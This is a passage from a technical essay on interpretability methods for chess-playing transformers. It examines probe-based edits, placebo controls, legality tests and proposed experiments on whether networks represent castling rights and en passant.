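Davis and colleagues edited their 12-layer UCI network about 498,000 times, each time erasing the piece on the square that the network was about to name. Their abstract reports that these edits "achieved an 88% success rate", against 41% for edits that used sparse autoencoders. The 88% is an average probability, not the share of edits that succeeded. For each edit, they added up the probabilities the network gave to all next tokens that could be part of a legal move on the edited board. An edit that scores 0.88 leaves 12% of the probability on illegal tokens.

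| Edit | Average probability of legal tokens | Legal on which board |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.7% | original |
| none | 41.0% | piece erased |
| probe direction | 88.8% | piece erased |
| activation from six tokens later | 62.0% | the board six tokens later |

The second row gives the score with no edit, and the sparse autoencoder edits scored only slightly higher, at 41%. The network usually puts about 60% of its probability on its most likely token, and erasing the piece there makes that token illegal. From this baseline, the probe edits closed about four fifths of the gap to the network's normal performance, while the sparse autoencoder edits closed almost none of it.

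Sparse features may still be useful for editing. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) reports six interventions on a small Othello network as evidence that such features drive its predictions. Zhang trained the autoencoders to preserve the network's predictions, whereas Davis and colleagues trained theirs to rebuild the activations. Zhang also edited individual features instead of using a board probe.

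Davis and colleagues compared their probe edit with a random edit of the same length. The network's top token stayed the same 98.75% of the time after the random edit and 0.05% of the time after the probe edit, so length alone can't explain the probe edit's effect.

They also give an example that is hard to explain as a ban on one square. After 1. e4 d5, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to moving the e4 pawn, which can capture on d5. They summed four probe directions to erase Black's pawns on d5 and e7 and add pawns on d7 and e5. This left the e4 pawn blocked, with nothing to capture. The network then gave almost no probability to moving it, although the edit had not touched e4, and gave 76% to moving the d2 pawn. This is only one position, but the result is what one would expect if the network computes legal moves from the edited board.

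### A placebo stronger than the pin

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* applied a stricter control to Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter searchless transformer. The study concerns absolute pins, in which a piece stands between its own king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen, so that moving it off the line would expose the king.

A linear probe identified pins much better than the study's three baselines: a classifier that received only the piece placement, a probe on an untrained network, and a probe trained on random labels. The study then computed a pin direction by taking the difference between the network's average activations on positions with and without a pin. Moving the activations along this direction changed the network's evaluation of the position. At this point, the evidence that the network used a representation of pins looked strong.

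Two further controls weakened this result. The first used a placebo direction for a broader fact, whether the king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen stand on the same line, regardless of what is between them. An edit of the same size along this direction had a *larger* effect than the pin edit, even though the two directions were nearly at right angles. In the second control, the pin edit often moved the network's prediction into a different bucket (a range of values) but rarely changed the move it recommended.

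These results are compatible because an edit can lower the ratings of all moves together. Suppose the network rates three moves at 62%, 55% and 40%, and an edit lowers each rating by 12 points. Every rating may move to a different bucket, but the first move is still rated highest.

The placebo also shows why a random direction is a weak control. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 3% of its length along any given direction, so editing along it hardly changes anything the network uses. If editing along the probe's direction has a larger effect, that shows the direction plays some role in the network, but the role could be quite different from its label. A fair comparison for Karvonen's edits, or those of Davis and colleagues, would erase a *different* piece by the same amount, but neither paper reports one.

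Attempts to find where Maia-3 detects knight forks ran into a similar problem. A fork is a move that attacks two pieces at once. An attention head is one of several units in a layer that move information between squares. *Fork around and find out part 2: one head does the summing* removed the output of individual heads in one layer. One head looks like a fork detector, because removing its output stopped the fork from being the top move in 62 of 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any other head.

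The follow-up, *Fork around and find out part 3: interpreting the knight*, repeated the test on forks made by pawns. Removing the head had lowered the score of the knight forks by nearly 3, but it changed the score of the pawn forks by only 0.10 on average. The head grades knight moves in general, and one of its largest effects is to suppress pointless ones. The original causal effect was real, but the head had been mislabelled, and comparing it with others in its layer could not have revealed the error.

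### How far the placebo reaches

Defenders of interventions can reasonably reply that king alignment is related to pins, since every absolute pin requires it. If the network stores alignment first and then combines it with what stands on the line, editing alignment should have a wide effect, and the pin direction could still have its own effect. The placebo shows that the study can't attribute the effect to pins specifically, but the network may still use them.

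The recommended move is also an insensitive measure here. Ruoss and colleagues trained the network to rate legal moves, so it doesn't need to compute that a pinned piece can't leave the line. A pin still affects how good a position is, but in many positions the best move would be the same without it. It would be fairer to test only positions where the best move depends on the pin.

Karvonen's edits largely avoid this second problem because he erases a piece that the network is about to move. They also let us predict which new moves will appear, which is more specific than predicting a change in value. Because of the placebo result, we can't tell how much of the 92% depends on erasing that particular piece, but the result is no reason to dismiss the moves onto vacated squares.

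Castling rights allow a stricter test because losing one makes exactly one move illegal. The researcher can predict which move's probability should fall and which others should keep the same proportions to one another.

### Designing the test for castling

No one seems to have published an intervention on castling rights or en passant. Gillin's *ChessGPT* (2026) comes closest. It probes a 12-layer network, trained on about 40,000 games, for all four castling rights and en passant, but lists interventions only as a next step.

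The matched pair without repetition, given earlier, suits this test. In the rook game, White's rook has gone to g1 and back, so White has lost the right to castle kingside. In the bishop game, White used those two moves on the bishop's way to c4 and still has the right.

The researcher subtracts the kingside direction in the bishop game and measures how far the probability of `O-O` falls, then adds the direction in the rook game and measures how far that probability rises. The second test is harder to pass because many kinds of damage could make castling less likely, but few would make the network start castling.

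In a network that writes one character at a time, the probability of `O-O` has to include the character that follows, because queenside castling, `O-O-O`, starts with the same three characters. The edit should also stay in place until the network has finished writing the move.

To choose the size of the edit, the researcher measures the average distance between the two activations along the kingside direction in a separate set of pairs, then moves the test activations by that distance. This makes the edit about as large as the change that a real loss of the right produces. Trying many sizes and reporting the best would favour the hypothesis, so the researcher should fix the size before the test and report the results for other sizes alongside the main result.

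They also provide a natural target. If the edit works perfectly, the network should castle in the rook game as often as it normally does in the bishop game:

`recovery = (P_edited − P_lost) ÷ (P_intact − P_lost)`

`P_lost` and `P_intact` are the probabilities of `O-O` in the unedited rook and bishop games. Suppose they are 2% and 62%, and adding the direction raises the probability in the rook game to 41%. Recovery is then (41 − 2) ÷ (62 − 2), or 65%. If the two unedited probabilities are nearly equal, the network's castling does not depend on the castling right in that pair of games, so there is nothing to recover.

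The edits below test whether the network uses the kingside castling right or whether something else explains its output. The last column gives the expected result if the network uses the right as the rule requires.

| Edit | Position | Probability of `O-O` |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract kingside direction | bishop game | falls to nearly zero |
| Add kingside direction | rook game | rises towards the bishop game's figure |
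| Random direction, same length | both games | hardly changes |
| Subtract queenside direction, same length | bishop game | hardly changes |
| Subtract another chess direction, such as "White has a bishop on c4" | bishop game | falls less than with the kingside direction |
| Add kingside direction | rook game before 5. Bc4 | stays near zero |

The queenside control only works if the kingside and queenside directions are separate. A king move destroys both rights, so probes trained on king moves may learn overlapping directions, and subtracting either would then make `O-O` less likely. Training the probes on games in which only one rook has moved and returned avoids this. As a reverse test, subtracting the queenside direction where White can castle on either side should make `O-O-O` less likely without changing the probability of `O-O`.

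The last row distinguishes the right to castle from a preference for castling. Before 5. Bc4, White's bishop is still on f1, so castling would be illegal even if White had the right. If adding the direction makes the network castle through its own bishop, the direction probably just promotes the text `O-O`. A model's preference for castling can change a lot without any change in the rights. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess transformer that follows written prompts about style. Under a prompt to castle queenside and attack with pawns, brief extra training raised queenside castling from 39% to between 72% and 87%.

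When the probability of `O-O` falls, the probabilities of the other moves must rise to fill the gap, so the test for unrelated moves is whether their proportions stay the same. Suppose that in the bishop game the network gives 50% to `O-O`, 30% to `d3` and 20% to `Nc3`. If an edit affects only castling and reduces `O-O` to 5%, the other two should rise to 57% and 38%, still a ratio of three to two.

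In the bishop game, White can also play `Ke2` or `Kf1`. If an edit makes these moves less likely along with castling, it may have weakened king moves in general. The edit might also make the network act as if White were in check, which rules out castling too. This is plausible because *The king token*, an analysis of a chess transformer's activations for the king, found that one main direction took its most extreme values when heavy pieces were giving check. Acting as if White were in check should also make ordinary moves such as `d3` less likely, which would show in the proportions.

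Probes can measure the side effects before the network has chosen a move. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) separates completeness, how fully an edit changes the target fact, from selectivity, how little it changes other facts. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies these measures to language models, with selectivity as:

`selectivity = 1 − d(after, before) ÷ m`

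Here `d` is the distance between a probe's probabilities before and after the edit, and `m` is the largest distance possible. Suppose a queenside probe gives a 95% chance that White has the right before the kingside edit and 85% after it. The distance is 0.10 and the maximum is 0.95, so selectivity is about 0.89. If completeness is 0.80, the harmonic mean of the two, called reliability, is about 0.84. An edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero. The probe that supplied the direction should not be used for scoring, since an edit along a probe's own direction is bound to change that probe's answer.

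*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a more powerful edit may change its target more completely but also disrupt more of the rest of the model, and then we can't tell which effect changed the behaviour.

### When the edit has no effect

A castling edit could fail even if the network uses its representation of the right to castle. In a transformer that reads moves, the text still contains `Rg1` and `Rh1`, and later layers can attend to the activations for those moves. An edit at the end of the game leaves those earlier activations unchanged, so the network could recompute the loss of the right from them. Applying the edit at every character from `Rg1` onwards would make this less likely.

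The two games in the pair also allow a stronger edit than moving the activation along one direction. The researcher can copy the complete activation from the end of the bishop game into the same place in the rook game. The board is the same in both places, whereas Davis and colleagues copied an activation from six tokens later in the same game, when the board had changed. If the full copy makes the network castle but moving along the probe's direction does not, the network uses something at that layer that the probe missed. If neither edit works at any layer, the network probably reads the information from earlier in the text.

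The same approach works for en passant, but it needs one extra check. In the single-step game given earlier, Black's pawn reached d5 from d6, so White's `exd6` is illegal. The researcher adds the direction for "en passant on the d-file" and tests whether `exd6` becomes more likely. But PGN also writes an ordinary capture on d6 as `exd6`, so the network will play the same move if the edit makes it represent a Black pawn on d6. The researcher should therefore use a board probe to confirm that the network still represents d6 as empty and Black's pawn as being on d5.

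## Comparing the probe with the moves the model makes

A probe can correctly find that White has lost the right to castle even when the network goes on to castle anyway. Only checking the network's moves in the same positions would reveal this. Some tests of the moves don't need a probe, and it makes sense to run them first because they take little effort and show which rules the network breaks.

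### What the share of legal moves leaves out

The usual test measures how often the network predicts a legal move in games it has not seen. One network that Balogh and Jelasity trained on human games from Lichess scored 99.85%. Those games average about 70 plies, so if errors were independent, about one game in ten would contain an illegal prediction.

Rare rules hardly affect this score. In the invented sample of 10,000 positions used earlier, 100 are hard cases, where White's king and rook are on their starting squares but White has lost the right to castle. Suppose a network ignores this loss and castles illegally in 10 of them. If all its other moves are legal, it scores 99.9%. Learning the rule would raise the score by only 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the difference between some of Balogh and Jelasity's networks trained on the same games.

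The errors are easier to see as a share of a smaller total. If the network castles 400 times in the sample, 2.5% of its castling moves are illegal. In the hard cases alone, it castles illegally 10% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the network castles in similar positions where castling is legal. A rate of 60% there would show that the network responds to something in the history of the game, while a rate of 10% would show that it does not.

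### Asking for a destination

A network may also avoid illegal moves because it would rarely choose them even if they were legal. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* addresses this with the prompts described earlier, which give the network a start square and ask for the end square. The researchers checked whether the end square it rated most likely was legal. The start square belonged to the piece that actually moved next in one version of the test, and to any piece with a legal move in the other.

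| Training games | Legal, piece moved in the game | Legal, any movable piece |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% |

With 200,000 training games, the error rate rises from 2.3% to 8.1% when the researchers choose which piece to move instead of using the one moved in the game. Ordinary legal-move rates can also miss these errors, because they test only the moves the network ranks highest.

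The researchers also trained versions in which some moves began with a letter for the type of piece, so they could prompt for the location of a knight, for instance, by appending `N`. The version trained on 200,000 games gave the location of a movable piece of the right type in at least 99.6% of cases, but its end squares were legal only 93.1% of the time when the prompt could specify any movable piece. Errors in locating the piece to be moved therefore can't explain most of its illegal moves, although it may have made errors in locating other pieces that stood in the way.

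These results provide almost no evidence about castling or en passant. The researchers left out pawns because pawn moves are fairly limited, so the test did not cover en passant. Castling could appear only when the prompt named a king's square, and the test positions came after 51 to 100 plies, when few players can still castle.

The method suits castling well. In the bishop game given earlier, White can castle kingside, so the legal end squares after `e1` are e2, f1 and g1. In the matching rook game, White has lost that right, and only e2 and f1 are legal. A network that always rates g1 most likely, then f1, then e2, is right in the bishop game but wrong in the rook game because its top choice is illegal there.

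The study's second score, R-precision, takes as many of the network's top choices as there are legal end squares and counts how many are legal. The same network would score three out of three in the bishop game and one out of two in the rook game. Its average over many such pairs would be 75%, which looks high even though the network ignores the castling right. The pair therefore needs its own score, such as the difference between the probabilities of g1 in the two games.

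### Castling in a matched pair

In UCI, the probability of castling is a product of two steps:

`P(e1g1) = P(e1) · P(g1 given e1)`

Invented figures show why both steps matter:

| | P(e1) | P(g1 given e1) | P(e1g1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop game (castling legal) | 64% | 97% | 62% |
| Rook game (castling illegal) | 4% | 50% | 2% |

This network seems to follow the rule in ordinary play, but when the researcher makes it move the king in the rook game, it castles half the time. It avoids illegal castling mostly by not moving the king, possibly for a reason unrelated to the rule. The prompt is also an imperfect test, because human players seldom move the king from e1 in such a position except to castle, so the network has seen few examples of anything else following `e1`.

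One unrelated reason might be that a player who moves a rook out and back is probably weak, and weak players may castle less often. Three games that reach the same placement can test for this. All begin 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Nc3 Nf6:

- Bishop version: 4. Be2 d6 5. Bd3 Be7 6. Bc4 a6
- Queen's-rook version: 4. Rb1 d6 5. Ra1 Be7 6. Bc4 a6
- King's-rook version: 4. Rg1 d6 5. Rh1 Be7 6. Bc4 a6

White wastes two moves in each game. Kingside castling is legal at the end of the first two but not the third. Two imaginary networks might give it these probabilities:

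| Version | Castling legal | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | yes | 60% | 60% |
| Queen's rook | yes | 57% | 15% |
| King's rook | no | 3% | 12% |

The queen's-rook version shows that Network B reacts to pointless rook moves in general, while Network A distinguishes the rook that affects the castling right being tested. With only the bishop and king's-rook versions, both networks would appear to follow the rule.

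### Checking whether the errors coincide

Once the researcher has the network's moves and the probe's answers for the same positions, the useful question is whether they go wrong together. Suppose White has lost the kingside right in 200 test games, and everything else needed for castling is in place:

| Probe's answer | Games | Network castles illegally |
|---|---|---|
| Right lost (correct) | 180 | 9 (5%) |
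| Right kept (wrong) | 20 | 12 (60%) |

The network is twelve times as likely to castle illegally when the probe is wrong. This suggests that the probe's answer and the network's move depend on some of the same information. If the network castled in about 10% of the games in both rows, the probe could still be 90% accurate, but its answer would not help us predict the move.

The probe and the network can make mistakes in the same games even if the network never uses the direction the probe found. In long or strange games, the activations may be less reliable in general, which would lead both to make more mistakes. Comparing games of the same length and type reduces this problem, but only an intervention on the activations can rule it out.

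### Opponents that look for illegal moves

No one seems to have published a comparison of probe results with the model's moves for castling. Balogh and Jelasity made the most thorough one for piece placement. Their 24 main networks cover six sets of games and four training objectives, and all use the same 12-layer design and UCI notation.

Three of the six datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase database, about 8 million games that Stockfish played against other engines, and about 16 million human games from Lichess. The first of the four training objectives is to predict the next token. The second trains the network on all the legal options at each step, with equal probability for every movable piece and then for every legal end square. The other two each add a linear board probe to one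 of these objectives and train it jointly with the network.

The second objective should especially help with castling. When White has lost the kingside right but the king can still move, the target after `e1` gives g1 a probability of zero. A network trained only on the moves played gets no signal this direct, because a player who doesn't castle may just prefer another move.

To test each network, Balogh and Jelasity took the first 10 moves of 1,000 games from its training data and let it continue as Black, always playing its most likely move. They chose White's moves in five ways, all legal:

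1. A random move.
2. The move that the network rates most likely.
3. The move after which the network gives the highest probability to a single illegal reply.
4. The move that makes the board probe's error largest.
5. The move that the network rates least likely.

The third method was always the strongest. It made the network trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games fail in 97.2% of games, although 99.86% of that network's moves in unseen games were legal. The Lichess network with the same objective had almost the same legal-move rate, 99.85%, but the third method made it fail in only 38% to 39% of games.

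The Lichess network seemed sounder mainly because its test games began with familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity replaced these with random legal moves and measured the share of games in which it failed:

| White's moves | Openings from the training games | 20 random plies | 40 random plies | 60 random plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Network's most likely | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
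| Seeks an illegal reply | 38–39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Seeks a probe error | 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Network's least likely | 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |

Every opponent caused more failures after 60 random plies than after a familiar opening. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network has not captured the rules of chess in general. They suggest it looks sound on familiar openings because it gives high probability to only a few strategically good moves, which keep the game close to those it trained on. They found the same overall pattern in 24 more networks that used a different design, LLaMA. The networks failed more often when they sampled their moves than when they always played the likeliest one.

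The extra failures probably have little to do with lost castling rights. After 60 random plies, many kings will be off their home squares, so the board alone shows that castling is illegal. A better test would start from short random games in which Black's king and rook are on their home squares but Black has lost the right to castle.

### Illegal moves and games that end too soon

Balogh and Jelasity count a network as failing these tests if it makes an illegal move or outputs an end-of-game marker before the game is over. When the strongest opponent played the network trained on 10 million random games, 44.5% of the games ended with an illegal move and 50.2% with a premature end marker. So fewer than half of those games are evidence that the network misjudged which moves were legal.

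When White played the moves that the Lichess network rated most likely, the network failed in 28.7% of games, but it made an illegal move in only 3.0% and ended the game too soon in 21.2%. Of the Lichess games it trained on, 70% stop before the rules require it, usually because someone resigns, so a network that outputs the end marker in a lost position may have learned when people resign. Balogh and Jelasity call ending a game early a rule violation, but a player may resign in any position, so it seems wrong to count it against the network's knowledge of the rules.

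Illegal moves and premature endings do not add up to the total failure rate, and the gap is sometimes very large. The Lichess network trained on all legal options has the highest legal-move rate of the 24 networks, at 99.98%, but it failed in 91.4% of games against a random opponent. Illegal moves account for 15.1 percentage points of that figure and premature endings for 1.6. Game length probably explains much of the rest. No training game lasted more than 150 plies, and the networks trained on all legal options became extremely unreliable beyond that point, where they may have produced text that was not a move.

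This also makes failure rates per game hard to compare. Against the random opponent, games with this network continued for 131.7 plies on average after the opening, compared with 50.4 for the network trained on next moves. The next-move network has learned to play like a person and probably checkmates a random opponent quickly. This network has learned only what is legal, so its games continue until they pass the limit. Counting only illegal moves and premature endings, both networks failed about once every 700 to 800 plies, so a per-game rate makes this network look far worse mainly because it played longer.

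The fair denominator for castling would be the number of positions in which castling was illegal but the king and rook were on their starting squares. Games could also stop at 150 plies with little loss, because few castling rights last that long.

### Where castling errors would appear

Balogh and Jelasity sort the failures into seven classes:

| Class | The network |
|---|---|
| Nonexistent piece | moves from an empty square |
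| Opponent's piece | moves one of White's pieces |
| Immovable piece | moves a piece that has no legal move |
| Invalid direction | moves, for example, a rook diagonally |
| Erroneous move | breaks a rule that the other classes do not cover |
| Structural error | outputs something that is not a UCI move |
| Incorrect end | ends the game too soon |

The class of erroneous moves includes invalid castling, along with jumping over pieces, capturing a king, moving next to the enemy king and promoting a pawn incorrectly, so invalid castling has no separate count. The class of immovable pieces could contain more castling errors, since a network may try to castle when its king has no legal move. Both classes are among the most common in every network, so many of the errors could involve castling, but the counts don't show whether any did.

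The breakdown of errors by piece is another hint. Networks trained on random games or on all legal options make most of their complex errors with the king. In UCI notation, castling is a king move, so these errors could include illegal castling, but they also include kings moving into check. Networks trained on large sets of real games by next-token prediction have more trouble with pawns. An unavailable en passant capture would count as a pawn error, but any other diagonal pawn move to an empty square probably would too.

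Castling errors would be easy to count separately. Black can castle only with `e8g8` or `e8c8`, so a researcher could search the stored games for those two strings with the king still on e8, then check whether a lost castling right, a blocked square or an attack made the move illegal.

The search for illegal replies could also target castling. Among the moves that leave Black unable to castle kingside, White would choose the one after which the model gives `e8g8` the highest probability. White can make castling illegal by attacking f8 or g8, which tests the conditions visible on the board. Testing the castling right is harder, because White can remove it only by capturing the rook, and another black rook must then reach h8 before Black appears able to castle. It would be better to start from an opening in which Black's rook or king has already moved and returned.

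### Whether the network plays from the board the probe finds

After showing that the networks make illegal moves, Balogh and Jelasity asked whether those moves come from a mistaken picture of the board. Their probe reads the last layer and labels only the 64 squares. On the Lichess network trained by next-token prediction, it classified 97.0% of squares correctly, or 91.8% excluding squares it correctly labeled empty. Three results led them to doubt that the network chooses its moves from the board the probe decodes.

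First, causing errors in the probe rarely causes the network to fail. The fourth kind of opponent raised the probe's error, but it made the Lichess network fail in only about 6% of games, fewer than when White moved at random. If the network relied on the board that the probe extracts, it should have failed unusually often in these positions.

Second, the two tasks pull the activations in nearly unrelated directions. For each task, Balogh and Jelasity calculated the gradient, which shows how a small change in the last layer's activation would affect the loss. In all 24 networks, the average cosine distance between the two gradients was between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means they are at right angles. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the board probe and the move prediction use independent parts of the activation.

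The measurement does not fully support that inference. The activation contains 768 numbers, and in a space that large almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. The network may also have used the board to work out its move in an earlier layer, so that the move no longer depends on the board by the last layer. In Karvonen's experiments, erasing a piece had almost no effect at the last layer but a large effect in the middle of the network. The gradients are therefore good evidence about the last layer but only weak evidence about earlier ones.

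For the third result, Balogh and Jelasity checked whether each illegal move made against the fourth opponent would have been legal on the board that the probe found. If so, the network may have applied the rules correctly to a mistaken board. Otherwise, the network played the move even though the probe's board was good enough to show that it was illegal.

The paper defines these figures inconsistently. In the table's caption, they are the share of illegal moves that are legal on the probed board, but in the text they are the share that are also illegal there. Only the caption's definition fits the paper's argument that low figures are a sign that the probe was closer to the truth than the network's move. That follows only if most of the illegal moves were also illegal on the probed board.

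Only 19.3% of the Lichess network's illegal moves would have been legal on the probed board, so errors in that board cannot explain the other 80.7%. The share is 2.3% for the version trained jointly with a probe. It is higher for networks trained on fewer games, reaching 57.5% for one of the Millionbase networks, where errors in the probed board might explain over half of the illegal moves.

The contents of the 64 squares are not enough to settle such cases when the move is castling. Suppose Black's rook has moved to g8 and back, the probe identifies every square correctly, and the network castles. The software can't determine whether castling is legal on the probed board, because this probe doesn't provide castling rights. If the software assumes that Black has the right whenever the king and rook are at home, the move counts as legal, and the network seems to have castled because its board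 was wrong. If the software assumes that there are no rights, the move counts as illegal, and the network seems to have had a correct board but not used it. The probe's results support neither conclusion. The same problem affects en passant, so repeating the comparison requires a probe for the full state.

Balogh and Jelasity also compare three sets of moves: those legal on the true board, those legal on the probed board, and those to which the network gives a probability of at least 1%. They measure the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of moves in both by the number in at least one. In the networks trained by next-token prediction with a joint probe, the moves legal on the probed board match those legal on the true board almost perfectly, but the network's own set matches them much less closely.

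Some of that disagreement arises because people prefer some legal moves to others. If a position has 30 legal moves and a network trained on human games gives at least 1% to eight of them, all legal, the agreement is 8 ÷ 30, or 27%. The network has broken no rule, and people rarely play the other 22 moves. Checking whether castling gets at least 1% has the same weakness, so the comparison should use only positions in which people often castle.

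A better probe does not guarantee much better play. Training the Lichess network jointly with the probe raised the probe's accuracy from 97.0% to 100.0% of squares, after rounding. After 60 random plies, the strongest opponent still made the network fail in 79.7% of games, against 86.4% without joint training. Balogh and Jelasity call the effect of joint training negligible. That seems a little too strong for this network, since its failures against a random opponent after the same openings fell from 49.5% to 34.3%. Still, the network improved far less than the probe, whose errors almost disappeared.

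### Networks trained to report the state

Walker and Lyons's networks also output castling rights and en passant, which a board probe omits. The largest networks tracked human games almost perfectly but made far more errors in random ones. Memorised positions do not explain their accuracy on human games. About 22.5% of the test states from those games also occur in the training data, but the largest networks got all 75 labels right in at least 99.93% of the others.

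These networks are trained on the true state, so the results show what such networks can learn to compute from a list of moves, not what a move predictor represents. They are still a useful reference point. If a network trained on the labels gets 99% of hard castling cases right and a probe on a move predictor of the same design gets 60% right, the task is clearly not too difficult for that design.

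The whole-state score also mixes very different errors. For the largest networks in the full random games, Walker and Lyons report the parts separately:

| States with these labels correct | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 squares | 81.25% | 84.97% | 92.08% | 87.44% |
| Castling, en passant and side to move | 97.53% | 98.34% | 99.26% | 99.93% |
| Squares and rules together | 81.10% | 84.64% | 92.01% | 87.43% |
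| Move counters | 84.85% | 84.77% | 86.99% | 65.92% |
| All 75 labels | 72.93% | 73.46% | 81.13% | 61.19% |

The transformer has access to every earlier move, while the other three designs keep a summary that they update after each move. Gated DeltaNet has the best score on the rules but the worst overall, losing most of its points on the two move counters.

The counters become a problem in very long games. Between plies 500 and 520, the four networks' share of completely correct states rounds to zero, although each still gets at least 93% of individual labels right. Human games almost never last that long, so the networks saw very few training examples with full-move numbers above 250. The drop isn't evidence about whether they can track a castling right.

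In the table, the transformer places every piece correctly in 81.25% of states and also gets every rule label right in 81.10%, so it places every piece correctly but gets a rule label wrong in 0.15% of states. It gets at least one rule label wrong in 2.47% of all states, and in about 94% of those it has also misplaced a piece. Gated DeltaNet places every piece correctly but gets a rule label wrong in only about 0.01% of states.

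A network that guessed castling rights from where the pieces stand would fail in hard cases even when it had the whole board right. The transformer can have made this kind of mistake in at most 0.15% of the states, or about 5,000 of the 3.3 million. How good that result is depends on how common hard cases are in the random games. If they make up 2% of states, the transformer must get most of them right, but if they make up 0.1%, it could be getting every one wrong. Walker and Lyons have published the test games, so anyone can count the hard cases in them.

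The scores of 97.5% and above for the rules need similar caution. The full random games are very long, and once both kings have moved, the answer to all four castling questions is "no" for the rest of the game. Most positions also do not allow an en passant capture. A large share of these states is therefore easy. Separate scores for positions with the king and rook at home would show how the networks do on the harder ones.

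### Castling from other squares

Random games change which positions occur but keep the usual starting position. Chess960 also changes the starting position by shuffling the pieces on the first rank, with Black's pieces mirroring White's. The king must start between the two rooks so that castling is possible on both sides. After castling, the king and rook stand on the same squares as in ordinary chess, wherever they started. If White's king starts on d1 and a rook on h1, for example, kingside castling takes the king to g1 and the rook to f1.

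In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to choose Stockfish's preferred move. They used the data of Ruoss and colleagues but removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They tested the network on positions unlike any in the remaining data, without forcing its moves to be legal.

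| Test | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% |
| Positions with extra pieces from promotion | 97.20% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% |
| Complete games of ordinary chess | 99.92% |
| Complete games of Chess960 | 99.36% |

The researchers describe this as strong extrapolation of the rules, and the network clearly hasn't just memorised which moves go with familiar boards. But it makes illegal moves eight times as often in Chess960 games as in ordinary ones. If the network makes 40 moves in a game and errors are independent, about 23% of its Chess960 games contain an illegal move, compared with 3% of its ordinary games.

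The network chose an illegal first move in 34 of the 959 opening positions, which is a little surprising because hardly any pieces can move in them. This may be because it sometimes plays a memorised opening move, such as `g1f3`, when there is no knight on g1.

These rates pool all moves, so they don't show whether the network can castle in Chess960. A network that never tried to castle could score just as well. In the tournament games, Stockfish also played the first ten moves for each side and may already have castled before the network took over.

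Mészáros and colleagues use FEN lines as input, which include castling rights, so their network never has to track them. A Chess960 test of such a network shows only whether it can apply a right that it receives. Their network also receives only the current board, so it can't detect that a position has occurred before and is easily led into repeating positions.

Castling notation creates another difficulty in Chess960, because when the king starts on f1, `f1g1` could mean either kingside castling or an ordinary king move. Chess960 software therefore usually writes castling as the king moving to its own rook's square, such as `f1h1`. A network trained only on games that write castling as `e1g1` or `e1c1` may fail to castle in Chess960 only because it hasn't learned this notation.

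Probe results in Chess960 can be just as ambiguous. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed the searchless network of Ruoss and colleagues for six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre. When they trained the probes on ordinary chess and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions, accuracy fell by between 1 and 12 percentage points, depending on the idea and the type of probe. They take this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. But a probe could also fail on new positions because it learned patterns specific to its own training set, even though the network still represents the idea. If a castling probe lost accuracy in Chess960, the network's castling moves in the same positions could help distinguish the two explanations.

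A small group of Chess960 positions avoids the problem of notation. In 18 of the 960 possible starts, including the ordinary one, White's king is on e1 and the rooks are on a1 and h1. Only the other pieces vary, so castling works as usual and is still written `e1g1`. A researcher could play out games from the 17 unfamiliar starts until White can castle, then give a FEN network each position twice, with and without the `K` in the castling field. If the network gives `e1g1` a reasonable probability only when the `K` is present, it can apply the castling right on boards it has never seen. Repeating the test with a piece on f1, or with a Black rook attacking that square, would check the other conditions of the rule.

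## What differences between kingside castling, queenside castling and en passant show

When each castling right is probed separately, the scores will rarely be equal. Suppose that on hard cases a probe is 94% accurate for White's kingside right and 90% accurate for the queenside right. Chance, the choice of test positions, the labels, the preferences of human players or the notation could each produce this gap. The network could also have learned the two rights separately, one better than the other, instead of learning a single rule, but most of the other explanations are easier to check.

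### Published scores for each rule

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* gives separate scores for kingside and queenside castling, but both round to an F1 of 1.00, and a guess from the piece placement could score as high. There might still be a large difference in the positions where that guess is wrong. AlphaZero and Leela can't show whether there is one, because they receive all four castling rights as input. The explanations below are therefore hypotheses about a difference that may not exist.

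The same table gives en passant an F1 of 0.96. This is lower than the score for castling, but the gap could arise even if the two are equally hard, because F1 depends on how common the "yes" answers are. Suppose two probes each miss 0.5% of the real cases and give a false alarm in 0.015% of the others. If White has a castling right in half of all positions, the castling probe's F1 rounds to 1.00. If 0.2% of positions allow an en passant capture, the en passant probe's F1 is 0.96, so identical error rates would produce the published difference.

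Some researchers ask language models to write out the FEN line for a game, which includes the castling rights and the en passant square. Walker and Lyons describe one such benchmark, Cooper's PGN2FEN (2025), as a test of whether a pretrained model can reconstruct the exact final position from the moves. A misplaced pawn and a missing `K` count the same in an exact-match score, so separating the rules would require comparing the FEN fields one by one. *ChessGPT*, a 2023 paper that shares its name with Gillin's, scored the line by edit distance, the number of characters that have to change to make it correct, which doesn't separate the rules either.

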